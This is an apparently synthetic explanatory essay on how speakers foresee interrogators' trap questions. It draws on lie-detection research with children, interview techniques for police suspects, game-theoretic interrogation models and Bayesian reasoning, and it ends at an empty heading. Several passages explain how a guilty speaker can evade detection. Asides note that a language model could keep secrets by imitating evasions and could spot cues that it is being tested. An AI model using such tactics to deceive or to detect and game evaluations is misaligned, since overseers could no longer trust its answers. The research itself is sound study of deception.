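# How a speaker anticipates a hostile questioner's traps and conclusions

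## What a trap question is and what it asks of the speaker

A trap question is one that a questioner asks because some of the possible replies would expose something the speaker wants hidden or commit the speaker to something harmful. The speaker here is whoever answers, and either party may be a person or a computer system. Barristers ask trap questions in cross-examination, police officers ask them in interviews, and parents ask them when they find a broken vase. To answer well, the speaker has to work out what the questioner already knows and what the questioner will conclude from each possible reply.

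### The child who looked at the answer

Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007), in *Lying in the Elementary School Years*, asked 172 children aged 6 to 11 not to peek at the answer to a trivia question, then left each of them alone in a room with it. Half peeked. Suppose one child who peeked read "Magellan" on the card, and the question is too hard for a child her age. When the adult comes back and asks whether she looked, she says no. The adult then asks what she thinks the answer is.

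The child knows the answer, but giving it would expose her lie. If she had not looked, as she claims, she would not know that the answer is Magellan, so an adult who hears her say it can conclude that she looked and lied about it. Psychologists call it semantic leakage when a later answer reveals information that contradicts an earlier lie. An article by Trum gives an obvious example from the version of the experiment that uses toys. A child identified the hidden toy as a red doggie and, when the adult asked why, replied, "Because I saw it!"

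To avoid the leak, the child can feign ignorance by saying she has no idea or by deliberately guessing wrong. She does this because the adult would infer her secret from a correct answer, not because of anything in the quiz question itself.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as the adult's belief that the child did not look. A child who works out that the adult believes this is using first-order theory of mind. Knapp, McGlone and colleagues, in *Lying and Deception in Human Interaction*, quote an account that illustrates this skill with a sponge that looks like a rock. The child has to set aside her knowledge that it is a sponge and take the view of someone who believes it is a rock.

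A second-order belief is a belief about someone's belief. The adult has one of these too, since she thinks that the child does not know the answer. A notation adapted from *TactfulToM* (2025), a test of whether language models understand white lies, makes the layers visible. Let p stand for "the answer is Magellan", and read "¬Bel" as "is unaware of". The adult's belief is then

Bel(adult, ¬Bel(child, p)).

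The child needs that belief to stay as it is, and saying "Magellan" would change it to Bel(adult, Bel(child, p)). To foresee this, she has to represent what the adult believes about what the child believes. Psychologists call this second-order theory of mind because the belief she attributes to the adult has two layers.

Researchers usually measure the two orders of reasoning with stories. *It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025) used one with 128 Dutch-speaking children aged 4 to 14. In the story, Marieke moves her brother Kevin's chocolate from a drawer to a toy box. Kevin sees her through the window, but she does not notice him. While both children are in the kitchen, their mother moves the chocolate again, to the TV stand. Asking where Kevin will look for the chocolate tests first-order reasoning, and 88% of the children correctly answered the toy box. Asking where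 Marieke thinks he will look tests second-order reasoning, and 81% correctly answered the drawer.

### Five kinds of trap

The quiz question about Magellan is a knowledge trap. An adult who suspects the same child could set at least four others.

| Kind of trap | Question to the child | How it catches her |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "How long did you look at the card?" | Any length of time concedes that she looked |
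| Knowledge | "What do you think the answer is?" | Only a child who looked is likely to get it right |
| Consistency | "What did you do while I was out?", put to her again an hour later | Her second account may contradict her first |
| Evidence | "Did you look?", from an adult who has watched her on a hidden camera | A denial contradicts what the adult already knows |
| Dilemma | "Do you mind if I check the recording?" | "Yes" sounds guilty, and "no" lets the adult check |

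A presupposition is something a question takes for granted, so a person who answers the question directly accepts it. A child who is asked "How long did you look at it?" can avoid this by rejecting the assumption ("I didn't look at it") instead of giving a length of time. An innocent child needs to be able to do this as much as a guilty one.

Knowledge traps depend on what the questioner leaves unsaid. Yeter and colleagues also told the children in their study a story about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons, "Who put something in my bed?" Peter says he did not put anything there, and Tom says he did not put an apple there. The mother never mentioned an apple, so Tom leaked his knowledge of it, and 73% of the children picked him out and gave this as their reason. As Yeter and colleagues acknowledge, Tom might have seen someone else do it, so a leak shows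 that the speaker knows something but does not prove guilt.

An evidence trap depends on a trace of what the speaker did. *The Modified Temptation Resistance Task* (2018) presents a protocol for studying lies in children aged 2 to 8, using a game designed so that breaking the rule leaves evidence the child cannot undo. A flat denial is then a poor lie, because the child also has to explain the evidence the adult can see.

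Skilled questioners combine different kinds of trap. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020) includes a fictional exchange in which a prosecutor asks a Mr Corleone about 20 million dollars that reached his bank account. Mr Corleone says he inherited it from his aunt Mary, who died a month ago. The prosecutor accepts this for the sake of argument, then produces documents showing that Mary Corleone died three years ago. Mr Corleone replies that he meant a different relative, Mary Rossi. The prosecutor accepts that for the sake of argument too, then says there is no official record of any Mary Rossi. The prosecutor has the documents from the start but holds them back until Mr Corleone has committed himself, which is an evidence trap. Each escape also commits him to a further claim that the prosecutor can check, which is a consistency trap. His second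 answer might have worked if he had given it first, to someone without access to the records.

### Cooperative talk and hostile questions

*Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher Paul Grice (1975), sets out the best-known theory of how people understand one another, which starts from a friendlier kind of exchange. It proposes that people in a conversation expect one another to follow a Cooperative Principle, under which each contributes what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice divided this principle into maxims of Quantity (give as much information as the purpose needs), Quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear). Hearers use the maxims to infer what a speaker meant from what was said. If a man reports that a friend likes his new job at a bank and "hasn't been to prison yet", his hearer assumes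 that the remark has a point and may infer that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation. Grice called a message conveyed in this way an implicature.

The adult wants to find out whether the child looked, and the child wants to stop her, so it is hard to say what their accepted purpose is. Grice saw part of this difficulty. He allowed that people with a common immediate aim may have conflicting ultimate aims, as when two people mend a car together while each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. He had also been drawn to the idea that conversation rests on something like a contract, but he found that some exchanges, such as quarrels, did not fit it comfortably.

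Later writers disagree about how far Grice's theory applies when speakers' interests conflict. Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, hold that models built on a strong notion of cooperation do not apply to courtroom cross-examination or political debate, where the participants' motives do not align. They offer a game-theoretic model instead, and prove that in it, conversation between players with aligned preferences corresponds to conversation in which principles such as sincerity hold. Pinker, in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, also objects that Grice's theory assumes people in conversation always cooperate, and so needs supplementing. Davies (2000), by contrast, argues that linguists tend to confuse Grice's technical term "cooperation" with the everyday idea of being helpful. *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on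 earlier work by Asher and Lascarides, maintains that linguistic cooperation remains essential even when the participants want different things.

The disagreement is partly about what "cooperating" means. The child is not sharing what she knows, but she is still cooperating in a more limited sense, because she takes turns, answers the question put to her and uses words in their usual meanings. Her lie depends on this cooperation, since "I don't know" protects her only if the adult hears it as a relevant reply and believes it. People mostly believe what they are told, and Yeter, Kooi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Leakage Enables Lie Detection*, suggest that this habit is one of the main reasons adults detect lies at about chance level in many experiments.

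A hostile questioner doesn't trust the speaker but still draws inferences from what she says. Grice noted that a speaker may quietly violate a maxim, which is liable to mislead, or may openly opt out, for instance by saying that his lips are sealed. Opting out closes the subject among friends, but it may make a hostile questioner wonder what the speaker is protecting. Hearers also draw inferences that a speaker would not welcome. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* discusses a bumper sticker from which readers may reasonably infer that not all Israelis voted for peace, although that inference weakens the case of whoever displays it. A speaker answering a trap question likewise has to predict conclusions that she would prefer the questioner not to draw.

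### Why an honest speaker needs a model of the questioner

Truthful speakers face this problem as well as liars, because a questioner can draw a false conclusion from a true answer. In a 2024 experiment by Yeter and colleagues, 125 adults read short stories in which a suspect answers an accusation, and judged whether the suspect was guilty. In half of the stories, the suspect was meant to be truthful and the answer contained no leak. In one of these, museum officers question a visitor about a vase that went missing on the day of a power cut, and he replies that he came without a bag and did not move while the lights were out. Readers judged the suspect guilty in 183 of 1,000 responses to the truthful suspects' stories (18.3%), against 89% for the stories with a leak. Some justified their verdicts by calling the answers indirect or evasive. The rate may well differ outside the laboratory,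 since readers of a detective game expect culprits. The visitor's reply is the kind of thing an innocent person says, but if he had foreseen how it would sound, he might have begun with a plain no.

An honest speaker can also look guilty by chance. The trivia game in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, a study of cheating and lying in schoolchildren, gives three possible answers to each question. A child who guessed at random without looking at the answer would be right a third of the time.

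Even a friendly follow-up question may require a judgement about the person asking. According to BOLD's *Children's shifting responses are more than what they seem*, a mathematical analysis found that when an adult asks "Are you sure?", it can be rational for a child to change an uncertain answer, provided that the adult already knows the right one and tends to praise correct answers while avoiding an outright "no". The question is then a hint that the first answer was wrong. It carries no such hint when the adult doesn't know the answer, so the child has to consider what the adult knows in order to decide how to reply.

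*Silico-centric Theory of Mind* (2024) reproduces a story from a psychological test in which an army captures an enemy soldier and asks whether his side's tanks are by the sea or in the mountains. His captors are certain that he will lie. He truthfully answers that the tanks are in the mountains, so that they will search by the sea. This is a misleading truth, a true statement chosen because the questioner will draw a false conclusion from it. If the prisoner had instead changed sides and wanted to help, the same answer would still send his captors to the sea. To help them, he would have to realise that they expect a lie and find some way to overcome that expectation.

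### Four steps and a disputed requirement

The speaker's task has four steps. She works out what the questioner already knows and why he is asking. She predicts what he will conclude from each reply she could give. She chooses a reply, which may be the truth, a lie, a dodge or a refusal. Then she keeps her later answers consistent with it. The child in the quiz room who says that she did not look has done only the easiest part of this.

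Many researchers hold that deception, at least, requires theory of mind. Yeter and colleagues write that a liar has to evaluate what the listener knows, believes and feels in order to manipulate the listener's mind. Ştefan Sarkadi, in a chapter of the handbook by Castagna and colleagues, models deception as a dialogue between a deceiver and a target that is trying to find out the truth, and cites the view that mind-reading is crucial for a machine to deceive or detect deception. But he also says that lying, as distinct from deceiving, needs no theory of mind to cause a false belief. The difference is intention. Sarkadi's deceiver aims to make the target believe something the deceiver thinks false, for the sake of some further goal, whereas a false statement can have the same effect without such a plan.

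The rival view is that habit, rules or imitation can produce the same answers, and research on very young children gives it some support. Ahern, Lyon and Quas (2011), in *Young Children's Emerging Ability to Make False Statements*, note that a small child's "no" to "Did you peek?" may express a wish that she had not peeked, without any attempt to make someone believe it. Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022), in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, also conclude that the first lies are probably spontaneous rather than deliberate. Melis (2010) similarly argues that hiding something requires only the desire that another person not see it or know of it, while actively misleading someone requires a plan to make them believe something. A child's failure to deceive is also ambiguous. *The Role of Inhibitory Processes in Young Children's Difficulties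 with Deception* (1998) reports that three-year-olds deceived frequently when the task demanded little self-control, so a child who blurts out the answer may understand what the adult will infer but be unable to stop herself.

This shows that one good answer to a trap question is weak evidence that a child thought about the questioner's mind, though it doesn't show that she could get through a whole series of such questions without doing so. She could keep her secret in the quiz room by following a rule such as "after saying you didn't look, never give the right answer". A language model could keep a secret by imitating the many evasions in its training text. In Turing's imitation game, where a machine tries to pass for human, the interrogator sees only the machine's replies, not how it arrived at them.

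The two views lead to different predictions when the circumstances change. Suppose the adult reads the answer aloud before asking the child for it, or asks something that every child her age knows. A child who follows the rule will still feign ignorance, which would now look strange, whereas a child who is following the adult's beliefs will give the right answer, because she can see that the adult can no longer infer from it whether she looked.

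## Working out what the questioner already knows

The child in the quiz room can be fairly sure that the adult did not see her look at the card. Most speakers who face a trap question have less evidence of what the questioner knows and have to estimate it from the clues he gives, many of which are in the question itself. In *Questions and deception*, a review of research on how to get truthful answers, VanEpps and Hart (2022) point out that someone who asks a question also signals what answer he expects and what he already knows.

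### Clues in the question

A question's presuppositions are often the clearest clue to what the questioner already knows. An adult who asks "How long did you look at the card?" appears to believe that the child looked. A single verb can also suggest what the questioner believes. In a 1974 experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed people a video of two cars colliding and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher estimates when the question used "smashed" rather than "bumped". Loftus and Palmer thought that the stronger word brought higher speeds to mind. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) suggest another explanation in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*. The researchers had seen the video, so people may have treated "smashed" as a hint about how fast the researchers thought the cars were going.

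The detail in a question can also show what the questioner knows. A police officer who asks "Where were you on Tuesday?" may know nothing, but one who asks "Were you on the second floor at about twenty to seven?" probably has a reason for choosing that floor and time. The order of the questions can be a clue too. If the officer asks about the evening, then the building, then the second floor, the suspect may see where the questions are heading. An officer who returns to a question the suspect has already answered may have a reason to doubt the answer. A language model can use similar clues to recognise that it is probably being tested.

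All these clues can mislead, because a questioner who knows little can still ask a detailed or presumptuous question to seem well informed.

### Questions that assume a problem

Minson and colleagues tested how much a questioner's apparent assumptions matter by comparing three ways of asking about something the speaker would rather hide. For example, someone looking to rent a flat could ask the landlord a general question, "How are the neighbours?" She could also ask "The neighbours are quiet, right?", which assumes there is no problem, or "How noisy are the neighbours?", which assumes there is one.

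In one of four experiments, 219 people tried to sell a used iPod to a buyer over a chat program, for a bonus of 5% of the selling price. The sellers knew that the iPod had frozen twice for no known reason and lost all its music. When the buyer asked "What can you tell me about it?", 8% mentioned this, compared with 61% for "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" and 89% for "What problems does it have?"

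The other experiments followed the same pattern. In a face-to-face exercise, 101 people played hiring managers who would earn an extra dollar if a job candidate accepted their offer. They knew that junior staff had sued the company and had kept complaining of mistreatment since. Every manager acknowledged the complaints when the candidate asked how many there had been. Managers asked a general question about the company's culture tended to talk about things like free coffee and "Casual Jeans Fridays".

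| What the speaker could admit | General question | Question assuming no problem | Question assuming a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing sick days, gossiping or doing personal things in work time (online, 900 people) | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Staff complaints (face to face, 101 people) | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| A faulty iPod (chat, 219 people) | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |
| Using work time for personal email or social media (online, part of a 500-person study) | 1.1% | 6.8% | 29.7% |

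The rates in the first and last rows are lower partly because some of those people had nothing to admit, while every manager and iPod seller had something.

Minson and colleagues explain the pattern by what speakers infer about the questioner. On a five-point scale, sellers rated the buyer's knowledge at 2.30 after the general question, 3.19 after the one that assumed no problem and 3.72 after the one that assumed a problem. They also thought the buyer who assumed a problem was the most assertive, and so presumably the hardest to put off with a vague reply. The buyer was in fact a script containing no information about the iPod, and overestimating the buyer's knowledge made the sellers more honest.

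This explanation probably accounts for only part of the effect. Independent raters scored sellers' honesty 0.88 points higher, on another five-point scale, when the question mentioned problems. The difference was still 0.50 points after Minson and colleagues allowed for how knowledgeable the buyer seemed. Sellers also rated the buyer after answering, so some may have judged the buyer knowledgeable because they had just made an admission. A general question also makes it easier to leave things out. The hiring managers rated their own honesty about equally in all three conditions, which suggests that many of those who talked about the coffee did not think they were deceiving anyone.

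A questioner who assumes a problem where there is none also makes a worse impression. Few people play online games at work, and people who imagined a job interviewer asking about it hardly ever admitted to it, however the interviewer phrased the question. They also thought less of an interviewer who assumed they did it.

### How interrogators hide what they know

A police interrogator can take the opposite approach and hide how much she knows. Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues developed the best-known version of this, the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, at the University of Gothenburg. The interrogator asks for the suspect's account, then asks questions that touch on her evidence without revealing it, and only then discloses it. According to *Scientific Interrogation* (Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues, 2025), an overview that Granhag and Hartwig co-wrote,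 the technique relies on the suspect's beliefs about the interrogator's evidence, which determine his strategy and therefore what he says.

Suppose someone has stolen a laptop from a second-floor college office, and a camera recorded a student in the corridor outside at 6.40 that evening. The picture suggests that he took the laptop but does not prove it. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues recommend the technique for this kind of evidence, since an interrogator with conclusive proof would not need it.

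| What the interrogator does | The student's reasoning if he is guilty | The student's reasoning if he is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interview, she lists innocent reasons he might have had for being in the corridor | "Did anyone see me? I'll say as little as I can." | "I'll just tell them what happened." |
| She asks him to describe his evening | "If they don't know I went upstairs, I shouldn't bring it up." He mentions the library and the bus home. | "I've got nothing to hide." He mentions the library, handing in an essay upstairs and the bus home. |
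| She asks whether he went anywhere else in the building, then whether he went to the second floor | "If I say yes, that puts me near the office. They may only be guessing." He says no. | "That's where I handed in the essay." He says yes. |
| She tells him about the picture and asks him to explain it | "I need a reason for being there." He says he has just remembered handing in an essay. | "I already told them that." His account stays the same. |

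The guilty student first avoids the subject, then denies it when asked about it directly. His denial contradicts the picture, which researchers call a statement-evidence inconsistency. When he changes his story to fit the picture, he also contradicts himself, which they call a within-statement inconsistency. If the interrogator had opened with the picture, the guilty student could have mentioned the essay straight away and sounded just like the innocent one. She only needs him to guess wrongly about what evidence she has, so she doesn't have to surprise him with questions about details he failed to prepare.

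The third step is delicate, since asking "Did you go to the second floor?" gives the suspect a clue about what the interrogator knows. The interrogator has to be specific enough to rule out an innocent explanation later, but vague enough that a guilty suspect still thinks a denial is safe.

### How well the technique works

*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2020) pooled the experiments on this question and found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and did so more when interrogators disclosed it late or gradually than at the start. The review also found signs of small-study effects, in which smaller studies report larger effects, often because those with disappointing results go unpublished, so it advises considerable caution about the size of some of these differences.

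*The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (2022) cites a very large estimate by Brimbal and Luke. They calculated that, under the technique, guilty and innocent suspects differ in their consistency with the evidence by 1.83 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.32), roughly the difference in height between men and women. Given the warning about small studies, the true figure may well be lower.

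Interrogators' judgements improve less than this might suggest. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues report that Swedish police trainees who had learned the technique told liars from truth-tellers 85.4% of the time, against 56.1% for trainees who interviewed in their own way. In an American study the figures were 65% and 43%, so even the trained interviewers were wrong about one suspect in three. Many of the Americans were experienced professionals, and the researchers suspected that they found it harder to give up their habits.

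### What suspects do about it

Suspects use what researchers call counter-interrogation strategies. Guilty suspects often decide before the interview whether to talk freely, evade or deny everything, and they keep their stories short and simple when they can. Innocent suspects mostly plan to tell the truth about what happened.

Guilty suspects also adjust their stories to the evidence they think the interrogator has. According to *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach*, a guilty suspect who realises that the police may be able to contradict a bare denial often gives a fuller story that accounts for the awkward facts without admitting guilt. If the student in the laptop case suspected there was a camera, he could mention the essay in his first answer, and the picture would then do him little harm. The technique works best on people who underestimate the evidence.

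People who overestimate what the questioner knows make the different mistake of telling the questioner something new. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* tested a way of encouraging this mistake with 300 people who acted out a three-part crime, such as stealing documents and collecting a hidden audio recorder. Each could enter a lottery for 500 Swedish kronor by convincing an interviewer of their innocence. The interviewer had evidence about the first two parts but none about the third. In one condition, she challenged even minor conflicts with the evidence as soon as they came up, without accusing the suspect of lying. Suspects in this condition gave away more about the third part than those she questioned directly without using evidence, apparently because they had learned that she tended to know more than she let on.

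Interrogators can gain when a suspect misjudges how much the interrogators know. A suspect who underestimates their knowledge tells lies they can disprove, and one who overestimates it gives them new information.

### Confess, tell a small lie or deny everything

Ispano and Vida (2023), in *Designing Interrogations*, use game theory to work out what a guilty suspect should do when he is unsure of the evidence. One of their examples is a telephone operator who may have left work before the end of his shift. He knows when he left, but his employer knows only that he missed a call at a certain time and so must have gone by then. The earlier he left, the earlier the missed call is likely to have been, and so the stronger the evidence he should expect.

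In the simplest version of the model, every combination of departure and call is equally likely. If the afternoon runs from noon to six, the shift ends at 3 pm under the values that Ispano and Vida use to illustrate the model. The operator gets 1 point if his employer lets him off, 0 if she punishes him, and −1 if she also catches him in a lie. She considers it equally bad to punish an innocent man and to let a guilty one off.

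Let y be the hour he left and m the hour he claims to have left. If the unanswered call came before m, his lie fails. The chance of this is (m − y)/(6 − y), so a bigger lie is riskier. If the call came after m, his employer still can't be sure, because an honest man who left at 3.30 and a guilty one who left at 2.30 both say 3.30. For claims between 3 and 4, she lets him off only if the call came later than 8 − m, which is 4.30 for a claim of 3.30. The chance of that is (m − 2)/(6 − y). His expected score is therefore

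(m − 2)/(6 − y) − (m − y)/(6 − y) = (y − 2)/(6 − y).

The score for lying depends on when he really left, not on the claim m. Later claims are more likely to fail, but the employer is readier to accept them if they survive, and the two effects cancel. Confessing scores 0, so he should confess if he left before 2 pm and lie if he left later.

If an operator claims to have stayed until 5 pm, his employer would believe him unless the call disproved it, because no guilty operator makes such a late claim in equilibrium. But the call probably would disprove it.

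| Actually left at | Confess | Claim 3.30 | Claim 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2.30 | 0 | +0.14 | −0.43 |
| 2.45 | 0 | +0.23 | −0.38 |

A guilty operator does best to confess if he expects strong evidence and to tell a modest lie if he expects weak evidence. No guilty operator in this example gains from a sweeping denial. Among those who lie, the ones who left later also claim to have left later, although each would do equally well with any claim between 3 and 4. A heavier penalty for a failed lie makes more of the guilty confess, and the value of asking shrinks to nothing as the penalty does. Ispano and Vida also consider laws that protect a suspect who stays silent when the evidence is weak. Under these laws, silence becomes an option for guilty operators who expect evidence too strong for a lie but not strong enough to make them confess.

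The model gives some support to late disclosure. If the employer began by revealing exactly when the call came, she would learn nothing from the operator's answer. She does best to hear his claim first. Then, if her evidence is strong enough to threaten the claim, she does best to prove that it is and let him withdraw the lie without the extra penalty. A guilty operator withdraws it, while an innocent one sticks to his story. The employer forgives the lie in exchange for a confession, whereas the Swedish technique aims to use the lie itself as evidence.

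Suspects may also learn from the kind of interrogator they face, not just from the questions. *Good cop-bad cop* (Ispano and Vida, 2022), a follow-up paper, describes a chief who sends a tough interrogator when the evidence is strong and a lenient one when it is weak. This works only if the suspect can't tell which kind he is facing, because otherwise he could work out how strong the evidence is.

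### Where the guesses go wrong

The operator in the model never misjudges his chances, because he knows when he left and how the evidence arises. Real suspects often don't know about the camera or the witness. According to a study of police interviews that Ispano and Vida quote, a suspect who is unaware of strong evidence against him may well begin by denying everything and decide to confess only when the police point out the evidence.

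Ispano and Vida also assume in their model that innocent people tell the truth and expect weaker evidence than guilty people do. They acknowledge that some innocent people confess, and that an innocent person may expect stronger evidence than a guilty one. For instance, someone who found the body and picked up the knife has more to fear from fingerprints than a murderer who wore gloves.

Many innocent people don't seem to make this sort of calculation. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues attribute their openness partly to a belief that the world is fair and partly to an illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how well others can see one's thoughts. Kassin and Norwick found in 2004 that innocent suspects were more likely than guilty ones to give up their right to silence. The innocent suspects often explained that they had nothing to hide and that the interrogator would see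 they were innocent once they told their story.

Being open helps innocent participants in most of these experiments, because a full and truthful account agrees with the evidence. But an innocent student might leave out his trip to the second floor because it seemed trivial, or deny it because he had gone there to meet someone he would rather not mention. His answers would then contradict the picture, as the thief's do. To avoid this, he would have to ask himself what evidence the police might already have and whether his account would fit it, and he is unlikely to do that if he expects them to see that he is innocent.

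## Predicting what the questioner will conclude from each answer

A suspect who guesses that there was a camera in the corridor still has to predict what the interrogator will believe after each possible reply, then choose the reply that leaves her with the belief that suits him best. Probability theory offers an exact way to make this prediction. The child in the quiz room, who looked at the answer and then said she hadn't, is a simple example.

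### From an answer to a belief

Suppose the adult thinks, before she asks for the answer, that the child is as likely to have looked as not. This starting probability of 0.5 is called the prior. She expects 60% of children who looked to give the right answer, 30% to say "I don't know" and 10% to guess wrong. Because the question is hard, she expects only 2% of those who didn't look to get it right, with 70% saying "I don't know" and 28% guessing wrong. These numbers are invented.

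Now imagine 100 children who looked and 100 who didn't.

| Answer | Children who looked | Children who didn't look | Probability that a child who gives this answer looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60 | 2 | 60/62 = 0.97 |
| "I don't know" | 30 | 70 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Wrong guess | 10 | 28 | 10/38 = 0.26 |

The last column gives the posterior, the probability that the adult assigns to the child's having looked once she has heard the answer. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

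P(looked | answer) = P(answer | looked) × P(looked) / P(answer)

P(answer) is the probability that a child gives that answer, whether or not she looked. The child wants the adult to think she probably didn't look, so she should choose the answer that gives the lowest posterior probability that she did. A wrong guess does this best, though "I don't know" is almost as good.

The adult's prior belief also matters. If the adult had been 90% sure from the start that the child looked, a wrong guess would still be the child's best answer, but it would lower that probability only to 76%.

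Honest children can use the same calculation. Two in every 100 children who didn't look will give the right answer anyway, by luck or because they have heard of Magellan, and the adult will be 97% sure that they cheated. A child who foresaw this could explain how she knew ("We did Magellan at school") before the adult drew the wrong conclusion.

### When the questioner sees it coming

The adult may be able to follow the child's reasoning. If she expects every child who looked to guess wrong, she expects 128 wrong guesses from the 200 children, 100 of them from children who looked. The probability that a child who guesses wrong had looked then rises from 0.26 to 0.78, which makes a wrong guess, previously the safest answer, the most suspicious. A child who foresees this will say "I don't know" instead, an adult who foresees that will suspect the children who say it, and so on.

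| What the adult expects from children who looked | Posterior after the right answer | Posterior after "I don't know" | Posterior after a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 30% "I don't know", 10% wrong | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| All guess wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| All say "I don't know" | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 2% right, 70% "I don't know", 28% wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The process settles only in the last row, where children who looked answer in the same proportions as children who didn't. If the proportions differed, children who looked would give at least one answer more often than the others do, and at least one less often. The first answer would raise the adult's probability that the child looked above 0.5 and the second would lower it below 0.5, so a child planning to give the first would do better to switch to the second. When the proportions match, no child has a reason to switch,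 because every answer leaves the adult's probability at 0.5.

A single child can't say "I don't know" 70% of the time, but she can ask herself what she would have said if she hadn't looked, and say that. If every child who looked did this accurately, their answers would come out in the right proportions.

Copying the innocent is also safe when the child has no idea how clever the adult is. If the adult expects the proportions in the first row, copying gives an average posterior of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.26 for a wrong guess. If the adult expects every guilty child to guess wrong, copying gives an average of 0.22, compared with 0.78 for a wrong guess. Whatever the adult expects, the average for a child who copies is never above the prior.

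So the child's best defence may require less thought about the adult than it seems. She has to imagine how an innocent child would answer, which means taking another point of view, but she doesn't have to work out what the adult thinks she thinks. Thinking about the adult helps her lower the adult's suspicion below its prior level, if she can tell which answer the adult doesn't suspect.

### Who gets caught

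Without outside evidence, the trap works only on speakers who fail to answer as an innocent person would. A young child may blurt out "Magellan." An older child may give the right answer because she wrongly thinks any child would know it. Innocent answers are harder to imitate over a long series of questions than for a single one, because the answers also have to fit together.

Outside evidence changes which answer is best only when it fits some answers better than others, as it does for the telephone operator who has to decide what time to claim he left work. If the adult has watched the child on a hidden camera, she knows that the child looked, whatever the child says about Magellan, so the camera gives the child no reason to prefer one answer to another.

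Copying is also easy here because the innocent children are mostly ignorant, and the guilty child can pretend to be too. She couldn't fake knowledge that only an innocent person would have. Suppose a suspect claims to have been at the cinema, and the interrogator knows that the projector broke down halfway through the film. If the interrogator asks whether anything unusual happened, an innocent man can mention the breakdown, but a guilty one doesn't know what answer to copy.

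### Speakers who want to inform and speakers who don't

Researchers use much the same calculation to model friendly conversation. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a listener interprets a remark by working out why the speaker would have made it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) describes the model's three parts. A literal listener considers only whether a sentence would be true in each possible situation. A pragmatic speaker chooses the sentence that best helps this literal listener identify the actual situation. A pragmatic listener works out which situations would lead such a speaker to say what she said.

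For example, suppose a teacher says that some of the children looked at the answer. The sentence is literally true if all of them looked. But a teacher who knew that all of them had looked, and who wanted to be informative, would probably have said "all". The pragmatic listener therefore concludes that some children probably didn't look. In symbols,

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(sentence | situation) × P(situation),

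where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bayes' theorem again, with the speaker's choice of words playing the part of the child's answer. It turns Grice's account of implicature into a calculation.

In the basic model, the speaker wants the listener to know the truth, so a listener who relies on it will take a guilty child's "I don't know" as a sign that she didn't look. Describing the child properly requires giving her a different goal. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains how to add goals other than informing, such as being kind to a friend with a bad haircut. A listener who knows what happened can then infer the speaker's goal, and one who knows the speaker's goals can infer what happened. An adult who watched the child look at the card can tell from "I don't know" that she is hiding something. An adult who didn't watch, but knows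 that a guilty child would want to hide having looked, can at least avoid taking the answer at face value.

The effect of a lie therefore depends on the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) estimates the effect of a speaker's messages on a "naïve" listener, who assumes that anything the speaker says about a fact has probability ε of being false. If ε were 0.05, "I didn't look" would lower this listener's estimate of the probability that the child looked from 0.5 to 0.05, even if she had a strong motive to lie. A listener who took her motive into account would lower the estimate much less.

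### How much a biased speaker can tell you

The child and the adult want opposite things, but many speakers and questioners have partly overlapping goals. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn in such cases. In their model, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe it, a person with private information sends a costless message to someone else, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk.

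Suppose a parent asks a daughter how long she revised for an exam, and any time from 0 to 10 hours is equally likely. The parent wants to estimate the true figure. The daughter wants the parent to believe a figure one hour higher, but no higher than that, because the parent would then stop helping her. If the parent believed whatever exact figure she gave, she would always add an hour. The parent would learn to subtract an hour, so she would add two, and soon the parent could learn nothing from an exact figure.

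A vaguer answer can be credible. Suppose she says only whether she revised for more or less than three hours. The parent's best estimate is 1.5 hours after "less" and 6.5 after "more". If she revised for exactly three hours, she wants the parent to believe four, which is equally far from both estimates. If she revised for less than three hours, 1.5 is closer to what she wants the parent to believe, and if she revised for more, 6.5 is closer, so she has no reason to lie.

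Sobel and Crawford showed that, under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium of this kind of communication the speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. The listener can learn more when the two people's preferences are closer. In the revision example, if the daughter wanted the parent to overestimate by 2.5 hours or more, even the two-range equilibrium would no longer exist, and the parent would learn nothing from her answer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

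The quiz room is an extreme case because the guilty child never wants the adult to know whether she looked. Once both have thought it through, the adult learns nothing from her answer. But the quiz differs from the standard model because the innocent children simply answer the question, and the guilty ones try to pass as innocent.

The result applies when the listener can't check what the speaker says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable information, in which a speaker may withhold information but can't lie about it. Police interviews fall in between, because the interrogator can check some of the suspect's claims.

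### Lying about marbles

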